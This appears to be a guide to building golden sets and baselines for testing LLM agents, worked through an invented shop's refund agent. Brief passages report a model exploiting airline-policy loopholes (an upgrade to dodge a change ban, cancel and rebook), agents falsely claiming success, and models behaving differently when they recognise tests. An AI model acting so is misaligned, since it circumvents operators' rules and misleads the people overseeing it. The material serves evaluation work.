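# Building behavioural baselines and golden sets for deployed language model agents

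## What golden sets and behavioural baselines are

A golden set is a reviewed, versioned collection of test cases that defines what an AI agent should do. A behavioural baseline is a measured record of what one approved version of the agent does, including how much its behaviour normally varies. An agent is a language model together with the prompt, tools and software that let it act over several steps, for instance by looking up an order, reading a policy and issuing a refund. Companies constantly reword prompts, add tools and switch to newer models, and any of these changes can break something that worked before. A team with a golden set and a baseline has a decent chance of finding the problem before its customers do.

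Sources use different names for golden sets. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025), a primer for managers, uses "golden set" for a reference, updated over time, of what a firm's best experts consider great work. Langfuse's *Golden dataset evaluation*, a guide from a company that makes testing and monitoring software, prefers "golden dataset" and emphasises that the data can be trusted because someone who knows the domain has confirmed what a correct response looks like.

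An invented online shop, with illustrative figures, has a support agent that handles 10,000 sessions a week. Refund requests make up 50% of sessions, order tracking 35%, account changes 13% and suspected fraud 2%. The shop keeps a golden set of 400 cases. Each of the four groups is a slice, meaning a defined part of the traffic or of the golden set. Measuring each slice separately can reveal failures that the overall success rate hides. If the agent began to fail every suspected-fraud session, the overall rate would fall by at most two percentage points. A single case is too small a unit to rely on, since one failure may be chance. For this reason *CASPER* (2026), a paper on regression testing for language model systems, adopts the slice as the right level, following an earlier case study on toxicity detection.

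### One refund request

On 20 May a customer asks for her money back on a pair of boots that arrived on 2 April. The shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery. She is 18 days late, so the agent should refuse and explain why.

To test this, the shop writes a case, which consists of a starting situation (an order database in which the boots arrived 48 days ago and no refund exists), a request (the customer's message) and the criteria for passing (still no refund, and a correct explanation). One attempt by the agent at the case is a trial. The transcript is the full record of that trial, including messages, tool calls and tool results. The outcome is the state of the world afterwards, which here means whether the database contains a refund.

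An agent's transcript may not match the outcome. The agent can write a refusal after it has already called the refund tool, or promise a refund that it never issues. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The transcript may end with the agent saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists.

A grader decides whether a trial meets a criterion. It can be code, a model or a person. For the boots, a few lines of code can check the refund table, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades against written criteria) can read the explanation. Anthropic sketches a similar case in which the agent should grant the refund. The case combines a database check that the refund went through, a rubric for empathy and clarity, a required identity check, a $100 refund cap and a ten-turn limit.

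A trace is the record of a real session in live use. Anthropic treats "trace" as a synonym for "transcript", but it helps to keep them apart, because a trace has no criteria for passing until someone decides what the agent should have done.

### What should happen and what does happen

Suppose the shop gets 400 late refund requests a week, and the approved version of its agent wrongly grants 3% of them, or about 12. The baseline correctly records 3%, because it measures how the agent behaves. The golden set allows none of these refunds, which is also correct because it records what the shop has decided its policy should be.

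The difference shows up when the team tries a new version:

| Late requests the new version grants | Against the baseline of 3% | Against the golden set |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Changed, for the better | Meets the policy |
| 3% | No change | Breaks the policy |
| 6% | Regression | Breaks the policy more often |

A regression is behaviour that was acceptable in the approved version but is unacceptable in a later one. At 6%, the agent grants some requests that the approved version would have correctly refused. At 3%, there is no regression, but the shop still wrongly pays 12 refunds a week.

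Merging the two records saves review time, but it can turn the agent's mistakes into expected outputs. Suppose a team runs the approved agent on 400 requests and saves its answers as the expected outputs without reviewing them. If 40 of those requests were late refunds, about one of the saved answers would be a refund that breaks the policy. A later version that refused this refund would fail the test, and a developer in a hurry might well change the agent so that it pays out again.

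In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured this danger in ordinary software. They planted faults in 145 past code changes from three open-source projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed. They then had a language model write tests from the faulty code and ran each test on both the faulty and the correct version. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. In one SciPy example, the fault made a default call crash, and the generated test required the crash.

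Between 83% and 91% of the fault-enforcing tests were still enforcing their fault at the end of the history that Charoosaei and colleagues followed. Tests come to enforce faults because generators of this kind accept a test only if it passes on the current code, so they repair or discard the tests that could expose a mistake. The same mechanism applies to a support agent, but the percentages should not be carried over, because the faults were artificial and the programs conventional.

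According to Langfuse, expected outputs typically begin as the agent's own live answers, which a domain expert then corrects. Until that review, an answer is only a log entry, and testing against it would compare the agent with its own past output.

A baseline is useful because no golden set covers everything people have come to rely on. Michael Feathers, the programmer who coined the term "characterisation test", recalls fixing a bug early in his career and getting complaints from users who had depended on it. He argues in *Characterization Testing* that a live system becomes, in a way, its own specification. The shop's agent might put a tracking link in every refund reply, though no policy asks for one. If a new version drops the link, all 400 cases can still pass while customers write in to ask where their parcels are. A baseline that includes the share of replies with a link would show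 the change, and a person could then decide whether it matters.

### Where the two ideas come from

The baseline comes from the characterisation test, also known as the golden master. In Feathers's version, the programmer writes a test with a dummy expected value, runs it, and replaces the dummy with the actual result shown in the failure message. The test then fails whenever the behaviour changes. J. B. Rainsberger's *Surviving Legacy Code with Golden Master and Sampling* applies the same idea to whole output files. The programmer saves the last output that someone found acceptable and compares each new run with it. If they differ, the programmer decides whether to fix the code or replace the master.

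The shared word "golden" is confusing, because a golden master is a recording of old behaviour while a golden set is based on reviewed judgements. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023), a paper on testing at Meta, describes two limits of recordings. A recording doesn't show which aspects of the old behaviour matter, and it doesn't help with a new feature, which has no old behaviour to record.

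The golden set owes more to the held-out test set in machine learning, a collection of examples with known answers that model builders keep out of training. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the principles of held-out testing to Bill Highleyman's 1959 doctoral work on handwritten characters. They then follow the spread of these principles to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which made shared tasks with unseen test data the norm in the late 1980s. The average error on the test examples estimates the average error on new ones if there are enough test examples, they are independent of the model, and they are drawn independently from the same population as the new ones.

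Golden sets can violate these conditions. Developers read the failures and tune against them, which makes the set less independent of the agent. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, because picking the best of many models on the same test data makes the error look too low. A shop that tests its agent every week cannot fully follow this advice. Fraud cases may also make up far more than 2% of its set, since mistakes there cost more, so the plain pass rate over 400 cases no longer estimates the success rate over 10,000 sessions.

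### Why exact comparison fails

Golden-master tests usually compare outputs character by character. Rainsberger noted that exact comparison often fails on images a human would accept. With agents this happens all the time. "I can't refund the boots because the 30-day period ended on 2 May" and "The return period for this order closed on 2 May, so a refund isn't possible" are both good answers, but a string comparison would reject whichever one the team had not saved. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this problem to an open-ended output space, in which one input has many valid outputs.

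An agent can behave differently from one run to the next even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random choice. *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on replaying agent failures, lists three reasons: language models do not give bit-for-bit identical results at that setting, tools read data that has since changed, and retries alter how many times a step runs.

Comparing the agent's path with a saved one has the same problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a "golden trajectory" test that requires the same tools in the same order as a saved run. Anthropic found such checks too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. The shop's agent can read the refund policy before or after it looks up the order, and either sequence is fine. But if the shop requires an identity check before any change to an account, that sequence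 is part of the policy and a grader should test it.

The same guide also scores how close two answers are in meaning. Ma and colleagues list this looser comparison among the replacements for exact matching, but warn that the threshold is hard to set. For example, "we have refunded you" and "we have not refunded you" share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings.

Overly strict grading can badly distort results. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing published research. One grader rejected "96.12" because it didn't match "96.124991…". Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and ran the model in less restrictive software.

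What works better is to state criteria and count how often trials meet them. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, gives the idea a compact form. In conventional testing, a regression means that the new output differs from the old one. For an agent, it means that

p(new) < p(base) − δ

where p is the probability that a trial passes and δ is the drop the team will tolerate. If the approved agent refuses 97% of late requests and δ is one percentage point, a new version has regressed when its true rate is below 96%. Bhardwaj also uses an absolute test, in which the probability of meeting a criterion must reach some threshold θ. The shop needs both formulas. The comparison with p(base) belongs to the baseline and would let the 3% fault live forever; the threshold belongs to the golden set. Since no finite number of trials can prove that a fault never happens, a shop that wants "none" has to choose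 a θ very close to 1. And because p is a rate, one trial per case says little about it.

### Regression suites and capability suites

A golden set can contain cases the agent handles well and cases it mostly fails. Anthropic separates these into regression and capability suites. A regression suite tests whether the agent still does what it used to do, so its pass rate should be close to 100%. A capability suite measures what the agent can do at all, and its pass rate should start low to leave room for improvement. The refusal of late refunds belongs in the shop's regression suite. A case where a customer wants to return two of three discounted items, having paid partly with a gift card, might start in the capability suite at a pass rate of 30%. Once the agent passes such cases reliably, they can move to the regression suite.

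Combining regression and capability cases in one score is a mistake, because gains on one can hide losses on the other. Suppose 360 of the shop's cases are regression cases with a 99% pass rate and 40 are capability cases with a 30% pass rate, for an overall rate of 92.1%. A new version raises the capability rate to 60% but lowers the regression rate to 96%. The overall rate rises to 92.4%, even though failures on the work customers already depend on have quadrupled.

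### Benchmarks, monitoring and A/B tests

A public benchmark also has cases and graders, but someone else wrote the policy. The closest to the shop's situation is *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on invented retail and airline support desks with their own databases and tools. Under its retail rules, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces, the agent must identify a customer by email address, or by name and postcode. An agent that followed those rules perfectly would be a security risk at a shop that requires a one-time code. A high score is decent evidence that an agent can follow a retail policy, which helps when choosing a model, but it is not evidence that the agent will apply the 30-day rule correctly.

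Live monitoring covers the shop's real customer requests, including ones nobody thought to write a case for. It can also expose drift, the gradual change that makes old measurements misleading. But it finds problems only after they have reached a customer, and there is usually no correct answer to compare the agent's response with. For example, a dashboard can show that refunds rose by 10%, but not which ones the agent should have refused.

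In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of the agent to different groups of real customers and compares results such as repeat purchases. According to Anthropic, this takes days or weeks and covers only changes already deployed. In the late refunds example, the version that wrongly gives refunds could even score better, since customers tend to be pleased when they get money they are not owed. OpenAI treats test sets and A/B tests as complements, which seems right because a test set checks whether the agent follows the policy, while an A/B test can provide evidence that the policy is driving customers away.

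Of the 20 deployments that *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined through interviews, 75% had no curated task set with expected outputs and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead. The other five teams had built their own sets. The interviewers saw teams in fields as different as human resources and infrastructure settle on the same routine. They wrote a golden set of questions and answers, collected real interactions, and extended the set with expert review. Question-and-answer pairs are not enough for an agent that can move money, because it can give a correct reply and still issue the wrong refund.

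## Writing down what the agent should do

The shop's refund policy began as guidance for human staff, who can fill a gap with common sense or ask a colleague. Graders can't do that reliably, so somebody has to turn the policy into statements that a trial clearly meets or breaks. Suppose the relevant paragraph reads:

> Customers may return unused items for a refund within 30 days of delivery, or exchange them within 60. Confirm who the customer is before changing an order. Large refunds need a manager's approval, and faulty items go to the returns team. Be friendly and keep replies short.

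Anthropic suggests that a good case should lead two domain experts, working separately, to the same verdict on whether a trial passes. This paragraph is too vague for that, because it leaves open whether the 30-day limit applies to the customer's message or to the parcel's return, how much money is "large", and whether an order number is enough to confirm who someone is. The product owner, who is responsible for what the agent does, has to settle these points. Suppose he decides that the date of the customer's first message counts, with day 30 included, that refunds above $200 are large, and that only a one-time code confirms identity.

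Rules can also come from the system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent receives before every session. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract checkable rules from prompts and tool descriptions. The rules cover the agent's replies, the order of its steps, forbidden sequences of tool calls, and the values it may pass to a tool. For an airline agent, AgentPex produced 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of steps. This saves a lot of reading, but the tool's instructions limit these rules to what the prompt states outright. If the prompt said only that "large refunds need approval", AgentPex would return that rule, and the product owner would have to supply the $200 threshold. It also cannot find a rule that someone forgot to copy from the policy into the prompt, so a person should compare the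 two.

### Hard rules, preferences and discretion

A trial fails if the agent breaks a hard rule, however well it does otherwise. The 30-day limit and the one-time code are hard rules. "Keep replies short" is a preference. The shop might track the share of replies under 120 words, but a long reply with the right refund still passes. Matters of discretion, such as whether to apologise, get no grader. They are worth listing too, because otherwise a later reviewer may turn personal taste into a criterion.

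A single score blurs the difference between serious and minor failures. In Sharma and colleagues' main example, an airline agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings but lost points for, among other things, telling the customer that her itinerary now made more sense. The prompt forbade subjective comments, but an airline is unlikely to block a new version over that remark. It might well block one that cancelled the wrong flight.

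For the customer who wants her money back for the boots on day 48, the criteria might look like this:

| Part | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Required outcome | No refund exists at the end, and the reply gives the 30-day limit as the reason |
| Forbidden actions | Calling the refund tool, promising a refund, or changing the order without a one-time code |
| Acceptable alternatives | A plain refusal, or a refusal with an offer to exchange the boots, since 60 days have not passed |
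| When to ask | She has two recent orders for boots and hasn't said which she means |
| When to escalate | She says the boots are faulty, so the agent passes her to the returns team |

It is easy to forget acceptable alternatives when writing down what the agent should do. If a grader requires the order database to stay unchanged, an agent that arranges an exchange the customer wanted will fail. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found a few τ-bench tasks where the written criteria accepted a legitimate alternative but the database comparison penalised any change.

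Criteria can also be too strict. Anthropic describes a problem in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where a task could require a script without specifying a file path, but the tests only checked one particular path. Similarly, a grader shouldn't require the date 2 May in the reply unless the agent's instructions require dates. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each case, which is a known answer that passes every grader. If nobody can produce one, the case is probably broken.

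### Cases in pairs

When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, it wanted the model to search when necessary but not for everything. The team wrote queries that call for a search, such as the weather, and queries that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. They needed many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests to get the balance right.

The shop has the same problem with refusals. If all its refund cases were late requests, an agent that refused everybody would score 100%. In live use it would turn away most of the other 4,600 customers who ask for refunds each week. Each important behaviour therefore needs a case where it should occur and a close relative where it shouldn't:

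| Behaviour | Should occur | Should not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | The customer asks on day 30 | The customer asks on day 31 |
| Request a one-time code | She wants to change the delivery address | She wants to know how long refunds take |
| Ask which order she means | She has two orders for boots | She has one |
| Pass her to the returns team | The sole came off on the first day | She dislikes the colour |

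The two cases should differ in as little else as possible, so that if the agent passes on day 30 and fails on day 31, the date is the likely cause.

### Outcome or path

Most criteria should concern the outcome, since a fixed sequence of tool calls rules out other valid routes. For example, an agent handling a refund can look up the order, read the policy and check the code in any sequence before it pays, which gives six valid routes. Checking the outcome also guards against agents that claim success without achieving it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that such claims systematically mislead LLM judges. The agent's claims don't affect the result of a query to the refund table.

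But the refund table can't show everything the shop cares about. If the agent pays the right customer without asking for a code, the table looks the same as if it had asked. An exchange the customer agreed to may leave the same record as one she never wanted. Identity checks and consent therefore need their own criteria.

Cao and colleagues measured how much a benchmark can miss when it mainly checks results. They ran three models four times on each retail and airline task in τ-bench, then had an LLM judge look for violations in the trials that the benchmark had passed. Depending on the model and domain, between 27% and 78% of these successes contained at least one violation. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% versus 61%), but a lower one (16% versus 27%) once trials with violations no longer counted as successes. The researchers also read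 all 131 flagged airline successes and agreed with the judge on about 94% of them.

These figures support checking the path less strongly than they seem to, because the judge also counted false statements, such as an invented price or a misquoted rule. False statements made up more than half of Mistral's violations on airline tasks. A grader can catch them by comparing the agent's messages with the policy and the tool results, whatever order the steps came in. Actions that broke the policy made up 24% to 35% of the airline violations, depending on the model.

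When one step must come before another, a rule about those two steps is enough. The shop can require a successful code check before the first change to an order, and all six refund sequences satisfy that rule. If the shop also banned looking up an order before the code check, three of the six would still be allowed.

Path rules, like any others, need an owner. Sharma and colleagues also marked their airline agent down for not fetching the bookings again after the cancellations. Checking is sensible, but the step came from a plan that a language model had predicted, so it should be listed as a preference unless the airline makes it a rule.

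### When the agent finds a way round a rule

τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, includes an invented airline that doesn't allow changes to basic economy bookings. In one task a distressed customer wants to move his flights, and the test expects a refusal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* recounts what the model did instead. It noticed that the policy let any passenger change cabin, and that passengers in higher cabins could change flights. Its solution was to upgrade him first and then move the flights. This cost more, but it was a better result for the customer than a refusal. The benchmark scored it as a failure.

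The announcement calls the solution legitimate, but Anthropic's system card for the same model, a technical report on its abilities and risks, describes it as exploiting a loophole against the apparent intent of the policy. The system card also reports a second loophole, in which the model cancelled a booking and made a new one. Either reading of the solution is defensible, because nobody wrote down what the rule was for. The agent did well if the airline is happy to sell upgrades, but not if the rule exists to stop changes altogether.

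When Anthropic reworded the policy to state the rule's purpose and forbid any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks, fixing these loopholes and other faults in set-up and grading. On the corrected tasks, Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, and its lead over the older Sonnet 4.5 grew from 0.1 to 10.4 percentage points.

The shop's own policy has a similar gap. An agent could exchange the boots on day 48, wait for the replacement to arrive with a new delivery date, and then refund the replacement. The product owner can close the gap by adding that the refund period always runs from the first delivery. When a trial fails in a way nobody expected, the product owner should see it before anyone blames the agent or edits the case.

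### How standards shift during grading

Even a careful product owner won't foresee every criterion. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) used the term "criteria drift" to describe how grading outputs changes the criteria people need to grade them. They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks. The standard task was to check a model's attempts to pick out well-known people and organisations in 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

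Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing the model's output, they wanted to require only that most of them were. Nine people in one short session are enough to show that drift happens, but not how common it is or whether it stops. Shankar and colleagues suspect that more time wouldn't end it, because the criteria were adapting to the outputs themselves.

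Later work found the same drift and a reason to be wary of it. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and maths teachers, ten lay users and five language models to write criteria before and after reading sample answers. Some additions were clearly useful, such as one dietitian's criterion ruling out the paleo diet after an answer had recommended it. But the criteria also converged on whatever the answers happened to contain. The dietitians listed no criteria about visual formatting beforehand and an average of 1.4 afterwards. The language models tended to describe what was already in the answers and did not add criteria for what was missing or wrong.

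In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether looking at outputs helps in writing criteria for spreadsheet tasks. Criteria written from the task and the source file alone passed 42.6% of wrong outputs. Criteria checked against an attempt passed 29.5%, although this method also had access to the correct solution, which may explain much of the gain. In a further experiment, they revised criteria using attempts from three models. Reviewing agents judged that 11 of 19 revisions improved the criteria and four made them worse. Some of the bad revisions allowed a mistake that all three models had made.

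Graders can change their verdicts without changing their standards. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Agreement between the two ratings was moderate (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect), but the average rating did not shift significantly and the researchers weighted their criteria much as before. Rating an idea out of ten is vaguer than checking a refund, but graders of tone or clarity could easily be this inconsistent.

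A sensible routine for the shop is to write the hard rules from the policy first, grade about 20 varied transcripts, revise the criteria, and then grade the earlier transcripts again. This is awkward in some evaluation tools, which require users to specify criteria up front (*Who's Keeping Score?*, 2026). The shop can clarify or add rules after reading transcripts, but only a change of policy justifies relaxing a hard rule that the agent keeps breaking.

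### Who decides

A panel knows more than any one person. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, dietitians set limits for sugar and fibre, while lay users asked for plain language and food they could afford. The shop would also want to hear from its fraud analysts, support staff and lawyers.

Panels are worse at choosing between incompatible readings. Two of Shankar's participants started with the same rule against hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" entirely and the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. No useful compromise exists between the two, and a committee may well settle on wording loose enough to allow both. So one named person should own each area of policy, consult the others, and record a decision. The product owner should own the shop's refund policy, except where the law sets the answer.

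One person will have blind spots. A simple safeguard is to give a second expert the written criteria and a few transcripts and check whether the two experts' verdicts match, though measuring disagreement properly takes more care. Other people can also contribute cases when one person owns the criteria. At Anthropic, a dedicated team runs the testing infrastructure, while domain experts and product teams write most of the cases, and the company encourages even salespeople to submit them.

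### The case record

Anthropic's sample refund case consists of graders and a few tracked measurements, such as the number of turns. A golden set has to last longer than the memory of the people who wrote it, so its records need to hold the reasons as well:

| Field | Entry for the boots |
|---|---|
| Identifier and version | late-refund-017, version 2 |
| Slice | Refund requests |
| Policy clause | Refund policy, clause 4.1, as of 1 March |
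| Starting situation | 20 May; boots delivered on 2 April; no refund exists |
| Request | The customer's message, plus facts she gives only if asked, such as that the boots are unworn |
| Criteria | Required outcome, forbidden actions, acceptable alternatives, when to ask or escalate |
| Order rules | Code check before any change to the order |
| Preferences | Reply under 120 words, tracked separately |
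| Reference solution | A transcript and final database that pass every grader |
| Paired case | on-time-refund-017, the same request on day 30 |
| Origin | Written by hand, or adapted from a named trace |
| Decision | Who approved the expected behaviour, when and why |

Teams will be most tempted to skip the policy clause field. Recording the clause lets a reviewer check a disputed failure against the rule, and lets the team find every affected case when the policy changes. It also reveals criteria that no clause supports. Some of these are decisions that the product owner made in a meeting but never wrote down, and the product owner should confirm them. The rest are somebody's preferences, and an agent shouldn't fail a trial for not meeting them.

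## Choosing which cases go into the set

The shop's team wants to use only 400 cases to get a fair picture of how the agent treats ordinary customers and to get early warning of rare failures that cost a lot. One sample rarely serves both aims. A random sample of 400 sessions would include about eight suspected frauds, too few to learn much from, while a set made up largely of fraud cases would not represent a normal week.

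### Where cases come from

| Source | Example at the shop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random live sessions | A customer asks where her parcel is | Failures too rare to turn up in the sample |
| Past incidents | The agent sent a replacement phone to a thief | Failures that haven't happened yet, or that nobody noticed |
| Support complaints | The agent refused a valid refund | Mistakes that please the customer |
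| Expert-written edge cases | A refund request just before midnight on day 30 | Anything the expert didn't think of |
| Adversarial cases | A caller claims to be the account holder's husband and to have lost her phone | Ordinary requests |
| Synthetic cases | A language model writes 500 refund requests | Much of the vagueness and impatience of real customers |

A random sample of live sessions gives the best forecast of how an agent will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with one model, had its successor write the next reply, and used the rate of bad replies to predict the rate after release. Among types of disallowed content whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions based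 on prompts that had caused trouble in the past were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The live sample was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was about as accurate overall as assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

Past incidents belong in the set even though they predict future failures poorly. A shop whose agent once sent a phone to a thief wants to know whether a new version would do it again. *From Craft to Constitution*, a 2025 proposal for engineering agents, recommends starting with cases from domain experts, then turning every significant live error into a permanent regression test, and finally adding adversarial inputs.

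Anthropic suggests looking for cases in the bug tracker and the support queue, but warns that user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. It is also skewed towards problems that hurt the customer, since customers who are wrongly given a refund after the deadline have no reason to report it.

Cases that experts write from scratch can cover exact limits such as day 30, but they tend to look like tests. Williams and colleagues asked a language model to tell tests from real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. A model that recognises a test may behave differently. The shop's experts can reduce this risk by starting from a real customer's message and changing only the date or the amount.

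*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) suggests choosing adversarial cases by whether acceptable and unacceptable agents would respond to them differently. If an attack works 90% of the time on both kinds of agent, one failed attempt doesn't help the team tell which kind it has.

### How synthetic cases compare with real ones

Synthetic cases are tempting because a language model can write a thousand of them in an afternoon, and sometimes they are the only option. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the automatic graders that monitor MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools. The failures the team cared about were too rare in live traffic to measure, so they built 570 synthetic examples of severe ones to check that the graders would catch them. Commercial models refused to write realistic examples involving self-harm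 or abuse, so the team had to write those largely by hand. The paper also warns that invented cases may underrepresent contested or culturally specific failures.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 that compare synthetic requests with real ones mostly find the synthetic ones too easy. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, studied a chatbot at a Warsaw university faculty. They compared 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook generated from the faculty's documents with 322 questions from a survey of students. The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' averaged 6.8 and were sometimes as short as "Timetable?". The chatbot's search tool put the right page in its top five results for 82% to 90% of the synthetic questions, depending on the configuration, but for only 53% to 55% of the students' answerable ones.

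Another 49% of the students' questions had no single page to find, often because they needed live or personal data. The synthetic set had no such questions, so it could not test whether the chatbot declined when it should. Choosing a design by its synthetic score would also have been a mistake, because the top-scoring configuration was the slowest and had no advantage on the students' questions. The students' questions came from a survey, so live messages might differ from them too.

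Other studies of search and question-answering systems have had similar results. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) found that synthetic questions were generally more specific and technical than real users' questions, which were often vague. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025), systems tended to score higher on synthetic queries, and the synthetic tests favoured systems built on the model that generated them. That result comes from a single test collection, but it's a good reason for the shop to generate cases with a different model from the one its agent runs on.

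The evidence for synthetic cases is more encouraging when they are used to compare models. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.743 between models' accuracy on synthetic benchmarks and their accuracy on human-written ones. However, the correlation depends heavily on which model writes the questions. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote them, many were too easy and the correlation fell to 0.276.

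An agent also needs a customer to talk to, and test builders often use a language model for this. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated customers on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, using the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with the simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent's job easier by giving every detail at once, staying polite and rarely pushing back. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Prompting one model to act more like the people in the study improved some features of its behaviour but made the overall match worse.

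The choice of simulated customer also affects measured success rates. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model playing the customer, and the agent's success rate on retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. When they recruited real people for a smaller set of tasks, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Testing with a single simulated customer would not reveal this gap.

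A high pass rate on synthetic cases is therefore weak evidence of live performance. The shop should use synthetic cases mainly where real examples are scarce, such as for a new kind of scam, and keep their results separate. For common requests, it can run the agent on both real and synthetic cases. If the agent passes a much larger share of the synthetic ones, the team should rewrite them or stop relying on them.

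### Why an enriched set needs weights

In stratified sampling, the team divides live sessions into groups and draws a chosen number at random from each. The shop uses its four slices as the groups and takes 100 suspected-fraud sessions instead of the eight that a plain random sample would contain. Suppose it then runs one trial per case:

| Slice | Share of live sessions | Cases | Pass rate | Weekly sessions per case |
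|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund requests | 50% | 120 | 95% | 42 |
| Order tracking | 35% | 100 | 98% | 35 |
| Account changes | 13% | 80 | 90% | 16 |
| Suspected fraud | 2% | 100 | 70% | 2 |

The agent passes 354 of the 400 cases, or 88.5%. This figure depends on how many fraud cases the team happened to include. With 200 of them and the same pass rates, it would drop to 84.8%, although the agent hadn't changed. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a paper on labelling grievances in text, explains that a pooled score over an arbitrary mixture "estimates no well-defined quantity".

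To describe live use, the team multiplies each pass rate by the slice's share of sessions:

0.50 × 95% + 0.35 × 98% + 0.13 × 90% + 0.02 × 70% = 94.9%

The shop should still report each slice's pass rate next to this number, since the agent mishandles about 60 of the 200 suspected-fraud sessions each week.

The weighted score also needs a standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary if the team drew a fresh sample. For a slice with n cases and pass rate p, the variance of the pass rate is about p(1 − p)/n. Multiplying a rate by a weight w multiplies its variance by w². The team samples the slices independently, so the variances add up:

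SE = √[ Σ w² p(1 − p)/n ]

For refund requests, the term is 0.50² × 0.95 × 0.05/120, or 0.0000990. Order tracking adds 0.0000240, account changes 0.0000190 and suspected fraud 0.0000008. The total is 0.0001428, and its square root is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 92.6% to 97.2%.

Adding extra fraud cases raises the overall standard error only from 1.1 points to 1.2, compared with dividing the 400 cases in proportion to traffic, and it cuts the standard error for fraud from 16 points to 4.6. Finding the mathematically best split would add little. In an application to student essays, *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) found only modest gains from optimal allocation over proportional allocation. The shop can safely choose slice sizes according to risk. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a reduced test set for detecting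 money laundering, goes further and keeps every illicit transaction and every hard lookalike, sampling and weighting only the rest.

Weights work only for cases that the team drew at random within a slice. A scam that an expert invented doesn't represent any known number of live sessions, so the team needs the origin field in the case record to tell which cases it can weight. If 40 of the 120 refund cases came from experts and incidents, the team should estimate the live pass rate from the other 80, which raises the overall standard error to 1.4 points. The 40 remain in the golden set as tests of particular behaviour. The team also needs to update the weights when the mix of traffic changes.

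### How many cases to start with

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures. Early changes to an agent often have large effects, so a small set is enough to detect them. Changes to a mature agent have smaller effects, which take many more cases to detect because halving the standard error requires four times as many cases. At a pass rate of 90%, the standard error is 4.2 points with 50 cases and 2.1 points with 200. Fifty cases could reveal a rise from 50% to 80%, but probably not a fall from 97% to 95%.

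The usual formula for the standard error is also unreliable for small sets. If the agent passes all 20 cases, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the agent never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals based on this formula for sets of fewer than a few hundred cases.

When there are no failures at all, a simple alternative is the rule of three. If the agent fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

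(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

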